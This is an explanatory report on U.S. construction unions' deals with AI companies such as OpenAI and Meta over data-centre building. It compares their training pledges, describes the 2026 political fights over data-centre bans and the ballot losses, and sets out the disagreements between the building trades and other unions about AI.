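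Press accounts made the deal sound firmer. The Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* (2026), a column, calls it a "first-of-its-kind" memorandum of understanding that commits Meta to a long-term partnership with organized labor, although OpenAI's national memorandum with NABTU was months older. McGarvey described a more modest deal to Fox Business, with open lines of communication, access to the unions' recruitment and training, and workers for Meta's projects "on an as-needed basis". Meta presumably decides when it needs them, and it can still hire open-shop contractors.

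Both sides can gain from this. In places like northern Louisiana, Meta needs more workers than either the unions or the open-shop firms can supply. The unions would rather have some of the academy's graduates enter their apprenticeships than lose them all to open-shop competitors.

Google's grant goes more directly to the unions. According to Levy, Google gave $10 million to a union-backed training program for electricians. Fore puts the pledge at $15 million and names the partner as the Electrical Training Alliance, which the IBEW and its contractors run. The larger figure may include money for other recipients. Google said the grant would help expand the supply of new electricians by 70%. That seems like a lot to expect from $10 million, which is 0.4% of the $2.5 billion that NABTU says the building trades and their contractors spend on training each year. Most of any such increase would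 have to come from contractors taking on more apprentices and paying their wages.

BlackRock's program is the largest after Meta's, and it favors neither union nor open-shop labor. BlackRock will spend $100 million over five years to reach 50,000 workers, or $2,000 each. That is slightly less than the price of the preparatory course in Rhode Island, so the money could pay for short courses, licensing help or support for people already in training, but not whole apprenticeships. BlackRock had not named the recipients when it announced the program. It invests in data centers, including Meta's in Louisiana, so it has a financial interest in the result. In July 2026, it joined Google, Ford and the workwear company Carhartt in an alliance to promote the trades, which Google's *We're announcing the Alliance for America's Skilled Trades* (2026) says will expand the use of proven training methods.

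| Company | Money | Partner | Training | Public promise of union work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.5 million over 5 years | NABTU, TradesFutures | Preparatory courses | General support for union careers |
| Microsoft | Not stated | NABTU, TradesFutures | AI literacy courses | None |
| Meta, academy | $115 million in the first year | ABC, CBRE | Five-week course with a guaranteed job | None |
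| Meta, union partnership | Not stated | NABTU | Route into union apprenticeships | None specific |
| Google | $10 million or $15 million | Electrical Training Alliance | Electrical training | None, but claims majority-union labor |
| BlackRock | $100 million over 5 years | Union and open-shop programs | Varies | None |

### Is OpenAI's agreement unusual?

Financially, OpenAI's agreement stands out only for being so small. BlackRock will spend 67 times as much over the same number of years, and Google's grant is about seven times as large. Meta's academy costs more per day than OpenAI gives TradesFutures per year. OpenAI was spending far less on construction than Meta or Google when it signed the agreement, which excuses some of the difference.

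OpenAI's public commitment is slightly stronger than Microsoft's or Meta's. Its statement with NABTU covers the construction of AI infrastructure and mentions union careers and labor standards, while Microsoft's deal is about courses and Meta's is mostly about recruitment. None of the three requires the company to hire union contractors. Vantage's earlier pledge in Wisconsin was more specific than any of these national statements because it named a site and a source of labor. The Tucson agreement went further and was binding.

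The unions credit their memorandum with OpenAI for a project labor agreement at a named site, and Microsoft and Meta don't appear to have a comparable result. But union members would probably have built most of that site anyway, so the result counts for less. On the public evidence, OpenAI's partnership with the unions is not unusually strong in money or commitment. If the unpublished memorandum contains firmer terms, they should show up in Georgia, where OpenAI will choose the builder itself.

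## What do unions and OpenAI do together in politics, and why do other unions object?

Construction unions fought restrictions on data centers in at least five states in the first half of 2026, apparently without OpenAI's help. In September, five of the unions joined the company in a new campaign group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which wants states to regulate data centers instead of banning them. Other unions worry that AI will replace or monitor their members. Few have asked for a halt to construction, but some think the labor movement is asking too little of AI companies.

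### What unions can offer a data center company

NABTU's chief of staff, Mike Monroe, considers community support part of what the unions sell, along with skilled work. "It's helpful to have us in the room," he said in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

Union representatives often speak for a developer's project at council meetings full of angry residents, and sometimes they are the only people who do. The developer's executives may live a thousand miles away, but an electrician from the next town pays the same power company as the residents who object, and she can explain what two years of steady work would mean to her. Levy reported that unions answer complaints about electricity, water and noise more bluntly than executives do.

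Union members who bluntly support a project at a local meeting may reassure a council member who already wants to vote yes, but they probably don't persuade many neighbors. At a January meeting about an Amazon data center in Hobart, Indiana, the president of an ironworkers' local thanked the council members for being "the adults in the room" and said that most of the people there didn't understand taxes or business. In Joliet, Illinois, union members sat in the front row with signs that read "vote yes for union jobs", and one speaker complained that they had bullied people on the way in.

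Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, is more conciliatory. He advises towns to work out what they need, such as millions of dollars for schools, and ask the company for it.

Unions also have influence with Democrats, which technology companies need because Democratic states have proposed many of the restrictions. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, told Levy that she struggled to get her own party's support for a bill to regulate data centers because it competed with a weaker one that the unions backed. In Colorado, state senator Cathy Kipp added tax breaks to her bill to try to win over the unions. "This was never going to get through without labor support," she said in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026). The unions still opposed it, and she withdrew it in May.

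### What the unions did on their own

State legislators introduced more than 300 bills to restrain data centers in the first five months of 2026, and in 11 states the bills included bans on new construction, Plautz reported. The table shows how some of the fights involving unions ended.

| State | Proposal | What unions did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Temporary ban on new data centers | Dropped their support for a bill to study restrictions after lawmakers added the ban | Governor Janet Mills vetoed it |
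| Colorado | Clean energy requirements and other restrictions | Opposed it, even with new tax breaks | The sponsor withdrew it |
| Illinois | Standards, including a duty for data centers to supply their own energy | Opposed it | It did not advance |
| Illinois | Two-year pause in state tax incentives | The operating engineers opposed it | It did not pass in the spring |
| Pennsylvania | Regulatory bills | Opposed them | They failed |

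In Virginia, the building trades also defended a sales tax exemption that helped make the state the world's largest data center market. Jason Parker, who leads their state council, finds the public's hostility hard to understand. If lawmakers give in to it, he asked, "What industry are we allowed to have?"

It's hard to know how much the unions changed these results. Mills may have had her own reasons for the veto, and technology companies were lobbying against many of the same bills. Colorado is the best evidence of union influence because the bill's sponsor, who had good reason to study the vote count, thought she couldn't win without the unions.

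In May, the IBEW gave its members a toolkit for urging their representatives in Congress to oppose data center bans and support labor standards. According to IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026), the union had also sent lawmakers a list of principles on data centers, which its legislative director said drew the most responses the union had ever had from Capitol Hill.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have had a part in any of this. The March statement mentioned public policy and "project entitlement", so the company and NABTU clearly hoped to help each other politically, and they may have coordinated in private. But the unions would oppose a construction ban even if OpenAI didn't exist. The IBEW, the electricians' union, counts more than 1,600 data centers under construction in the United States, and OpenAI had seven sites under development that spring.

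The unions support some regulation. After lobbying by a carpenters' union, New Jersey lawmakers quickly advanced a bill that ties data center tax breaks to wage and labor rules. A California bill with early IBEW support would speed up permits for projects that meet labor and environmental standards. Twelve other states already attach wage or labor conditions to their tax incentives, Plautz noted. Bills introduced in Michigan would require registered apprenticeships, prevailing wages and project labor agreements before a data center could get special electricity rates, according to the lobbying firm MultiState.

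Laws like these could do more for construction workers than anything OpenAI has publicly promised, because a developer would have to comply or lose money. They also explain some of the unions' tactics, since a legislator who wants to regulate data centers can offer labor standards in exchange for union support, while one who wants to ban them outright can't.

### The American Infrastructure Alliance

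OpenAI and some of the unions became open political partners on 28 September 2026, when the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) announced itself as the first nationwide coalition of labor and business on data centers. Its corporate backers are OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and the data center operator QTS, according to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026).

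These companies already had close ties. Blackstone owns QTS, and Blackstone funds helped finance OpenAI's Michigan campus. SoftBank's energy company is OpenAI's landlord in southern Ohio. So the Alliance doesn't represent the whole industry, and Nichols does not list Microsoft, Meta, Google or Amazon among its backers.

He names five NABTU affiliates, mostly from the electrical and mechanical trades: the IBEW, the UA (plumbers and pipefitters), SMART (sheet metal workers), the ironworkers and the insulators. He doesn't name NABTU itself, which doesn't appear to have joined, or its nine other affiliates, which include the laborers, the operating engineers and the Teamsters.

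The Alliance is therefore not formally part of OpenAI's partnership with NABTU, though it has similar aims. Neither organization seems to have explained NABTU's absence. NABTU may have preferred to let each union decide. It would have had trouble speaking for all 14, since the Teamsters' president was then campaigning for limits on AI.

The Alliance's first campaigns are in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where OpenAI has sites, and in Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. Michigan is not on the list, although its next governor might impose a moratorium.

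The Alliance wants to help state and local officials write standards for data centers in 2027, and it hopes that in return they will not ban new ones. The companies are paying for advertisements, including one in Texas that appeals to Governor Greg Abbott. The unions are supposed to get their members to talk to officials. Kenneth Cooper, the IBEW's president, said that "blanket bans" would threaten middle-class jobs.

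In the group's own polling in Ohio, 67% of people viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably. Opinion reversed when the pollsters described data centers that came with pledges to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue.

The Alliance can use that result to choose which promises to advertise, but it doesn't show that the promises would work. The respondents heard about an ideal data center and had no particular reason to doubt it. Residents at a real hearing know which company is making the pledge and can ask what happens if the company breaks it. The poll would have been more informative if it had also tested opponents' objections.

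The Alliance is separate from the industry's election spending. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president and the investor Marc Andreessen backed a group that claimed to have $50 million for pro-data-center campaigns, starting in three battleground states. In Ohio, a pro-data-center group reportedly linked to Andreessen spent at least $2.54 million on television ads before the November election, according to *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (Truthdig, 2026). OpenAI's political allies include construction unions and wealthy technology investors, who might agree on little apart from data centers.

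### Governors and voters turned against data centers

Public opposition to data centers grew while the unions were lobbying. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in March to 61% in July, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). Another pollster, Heatmap Pro, put it at 75% in August, but the polls may have asked different questions, which could explain part of the jump from July.

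On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large new data centers. The legislature had already passed a one-year ban, but Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, acted by executive order instead, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. The state plans to spend the year writing rules that protect residents and the environment, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*.

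Abbott, a Republican who had recruited data centers to Texas for years, halted approvals for new ones in early August and ordered an audit. A few weeks later he said the companies had "dug their own grave". Texas has three of OpenAI's sites, but its unions are relatively weak, so the building trades probably had little influence over his decision.

In Pennsylvania, the unions couldn't prevent regulation of data centers, but they did get labor terms into one version of it. When Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, celebrated Amazon's $20 billion investment in 2025, Bair stood beside him. In May 2026, Shapiro proposed standards he had written with union leaders, which would require developers to submit training plans, pay prevailing wages and create at least 200 construction jobs. That August, he signed an executive order that tightened the rules for data centers.

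Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March to pause all new data center construction until the country has AI safeguards. It has not become law. The IBEW campaigned against such bans, but this one was unlikely to pass anyway, given how friendly the White House was with the technology companies.

The clearest defeat came in the midterm elections on 3 November. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data center construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers in all but one. Mahoney (2026) found in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that anger over utility costs and pollution drove many of the votes.

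Just over half of the measures were in Ohio, one of the Alliance's seven states. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Granville, Piqua and at least three other places approved outright bans, and four more banned data centers that use over 25 megawatts. The Michigan campus will use 56 times that much power. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

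The votes weren't a fair test of the Alliance, which was five weeks old and had planned for 2027. They also weren't a random sample of American towns, since a measure usually reaches the ballot because somebody nearby is already angry. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. But 40 losses in 41 votes is hard to explain by selection alone, especially since the statewide Ohio poll found much the same opinion.

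Democrats saw data centers as a political opportunity. Sherrod Brown made them central to his successful Senate campaign in Ohio and called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Both parties ran ads attacking the industry, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost of the midterm ad fight at $173 million.

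The unions did much better with legislators than with voters. A few undecided Democrats can determine whether a bill passes a statehouse, and a union they depend on can get a meeting with each of them, but its members cast only a few of the thousands of votes in a referendum. As more of the dispute moves to local ballots, OpenAI will get less political help from the building trades unless the unions can also persuade other voters.

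### Where the unions disagree

The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, represents nearly 15 million workers through 65 unions, and NABTU is one of its largest members. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) contrasts the construction unions with the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters, which want restrictions on AI. The two sides do differ, but they are mostly fighting about different issues.

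The Teamsters' main concern is driverless vehicles. Their president, Sean O'Brien, wants every robotaxi and autonomous truck to carry a human "safety operator". Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, described robotaxis as "designed to get rid of the driver". The companies reply that human drivers kill and injure too many people, and the head of the self-driving truck company Aurora calls trucking a dangerous and unhealthy job. The Teamsters can pursue their demand for human operators without stopping data center construction. They also have construction members, so the division between unions exists within the Teamsters too.

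The AFL-CIO is pressing state legislatures for laws against AI that monitors workers or makes health care decisions without human oversight. At its convention in June, leaders also urged potential 2028 presidential candidates to support significant regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

The convention adopted a resolution that demanded union labor on data center construction and said technology companies should pay their share of energy and water costs, but it didn't oppose data centers themselves. Another resolution, the AFL-CIO's *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), called for protecting job quality from AI while expanding union apprenticeships and continuing to support NABTU.

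Support for a moratorium is also weaker than it appeared in April, when about half a dozen union leaders stood with Sanders as he called for one. Only two of them explicitly backed a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law.

| Union | Position on a moratorium | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Supports Sanders' bill | Unsafe staffing, surveillance, AI in place of nurses' judgment |
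| Association of Flight Attendants | Its president wants a slowdown, but the union has not endorsed the bill | Monitoring and job loss |
| American Federation of Teachers | Does not support one, though an affiliate for professors does | Safeguards and protections |
| AFL-CIO | Its June resolution asked for union labor and AI safeguards instead | Surveillance, hiring, intellectual property |
| IBEW | Opposes one | Construction jobs and labor standards |

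Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, thought the AFL-CIO's resolution fell short. She wants unions from every sector to meet and decide how AI should develop, instead of reacting to it and adding labor provisions afterward. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, has called the conflict a "false choice" and said policy can benefit both sides.

Shuler's answer works for some of the disagreements. A state could require union labor at a data center and also forbid employers to use AI to spy on their staff. It works less well when the two groups want opposite things from the same budget. AFSCME, which represents public employees, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* that billions of dollars a year in data center subsidies endanger funding for public services. The Virginia trades defended one of those subsidies, though a tax exemption that creates work for electricians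 can also leave less money to pay public employees such as librarians.

SMART, which belongs to the Alliance but also represents railroad workers, has the same conflict in its own policy. In *2026 AFL-CIO convention delegates plan a unionized future*, SMART objects to employers' use of AI for surveillance and to data centers that rely on "corporate tax giveaways". OpenAI's campus in Michigan, where SMART's members work under the labor agreement, has a 50% local property tax break.

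### Do the building trades gain at other workers' expense?

This charge rests partly on remarks Altman made in March about the balance of power between labor and capital. He expected businesses to soon trust AI systems, as they would a senior employee, with tasks that take days or weeks, and he described founders trying to build companies with no staff. He said that if there were an easy answer, somebody would have acted on it already, "so I don't think anyone knows what to do" (Lichtenberg's account).

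Jacobin makes the basic argument that data centers create jobs now, while AI may eliminate jobs later, and that the two kinds of jobs mostly belong to different people. A pipefitter who spends two years working on a data center campus gets good wages and pension contributions. The computers inside may then do the work of insurance clerks or programmers who had no say in the deal.

This alone doesn't show that the trades have done anything wrong. Construction workers have always built things that put other people out of work, such as automated warehouses, and electricians aren't expected to inspect a customer's business plan. The objection to the trades' political lobbying is much stronger. Sanders' bill would ban data center construction until the country has AI safeguards. Nurses and flight attendants can't easily make OpenAI bargain with them, because they don't work for it, but the threat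 of a construction ban would get its attention. By lobbying against every such ban, the building trades weaken one of the few kinds of leverage other workers have.

The trades also use influence they share with other unions. A Democratic legislator listens to the IBEW partly because the labor movement as a whole helps elect Democrats. If the electricians use that goodwill to defeat electricity or tax rules for data centers, other union members may pay higher power bills or lose public services, and they get none of the construction work.

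The building trades unions seem to have asked OpenAI for little on behalf of anyone else. The terms they have made public cover apprenticeships, labor standards and jobs in construction. The teachers' union got Microsoft and Anthropic to accept binding rules on student privacy. Jacobin argues that public hostility to data centers has put the building trades in a good position to demand job protection and a share of AI's profits. They could presumably demand some of that for other workers too.

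The trades have several answers. Members depend on their union for jobs, and without construction they are "basically on unemployment", as Todd Vachon, a labor scholar at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law. Legislators sometimes dismiss data centers because the construction jobs are temporary, but Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, pointed out that a construction career is "a string of temporary jobs". A moratorium could cause immediate layoffs in a local that depends on data centers, like the one around Washington, D.C. The harm to office workers is less certain and depends on how employers use AI.

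Other unions also cooperate with AI companies. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic fund the teachers' training academy, and Microsoft has worked with the AFL-CIO on AI skills. It would be inconsistent to accept teachers taking money from these companies but expect pipefitters to refuse wages from them. Arthur Wheaton, a labor scholar at Cornell, told Bomey that unions have never had to agree on everything, since one may gain from something that hurts another.

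These answers justify taking the work, but they are less convincing as a defense of lobbying against a temporary pause. Nationally, the trades would lose less from a pause than their leaders imply, because data centers made up only 2.3% of American construction spending in spring 2026, according to Census figures that Bloomberg Law cites. (Plautz gives nearly 30%, which can only be right for a much narrower category of buildings.) But the losses would fall heavily on a few locals around cities like Washington and Columbus, and those locals understandably put their own members first.

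### Would the data centers be built anyway?

Mark McManus, the president of the UA, answered the unions' critics by telling Levy that even if his union supported a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built." In NEOtrans' *Cleveland Trades Council urges data center regulations, not ban*, the Cleveland building trades council similarly argues that somebody will build the data centers somewhere, so greater Cleveland might as well get the jobs.

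McManus is mostly right if he means that one union can't stop construction by refusing to work. Open-shop companies would take many of the jobs, and the union would lose customers that it might not win back, as the Baton Rouge electricians did after their nuclear plant. But if UA members work on close to the 90% of projects he claims, a joint refusal by the pipefitters and electricians would delay many buildings, particularly in strongly unionized places like southeast Michigan. This is very unlikely, because members need the income and many have signed contracts that ban strikes.

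Local opposition often fails too. Saline Township voted against OpenAI's campus, but the developer sued and built it anyway. When a town keeps a data center out, the company can look for another town. Nate Bernstein, who runs a labor coalition in Colorado, warned that Kipp's bill could push construction into Wyoming, where developers might burn more fossil fuels.

State governments have been harder to get around. New York's order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). The pause lasts only a year, so the projects may only be delayed, and some could move to other states. The sum is smaller than the $16 billion construction cost of the Michigan campus, so New York by itself hardly changes the national total. Texas is more worrying for the industry because developers turned away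 elsewhere might have gone there. If several large states paused at once, companies would run out of good alternatives, and some projects would wait for years or never happen.

The unions' own political record is the best evidence against McManus. Kipp thought her restrictions could pass only with labor's support, and Monroe tells companies that the unions' presence helps get projects approved. If data centers were built regardless of what unions did, that help would make no difference, and OpenAI would have had little reason to join an alliance with them.

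McManus also treats supporting a moratorium as the only alternative to the unions' current position, but there are others. The UA could send its members to every data center that wants them and stay out of the fights over electricity rules and tax breaks. Or, in return for its support, it could ask OpenAI for commitments to the nurses, teachers and office workers who may have to compete with OpenAI's products. Pipefitters would lose much less work under either option than under a boycott.
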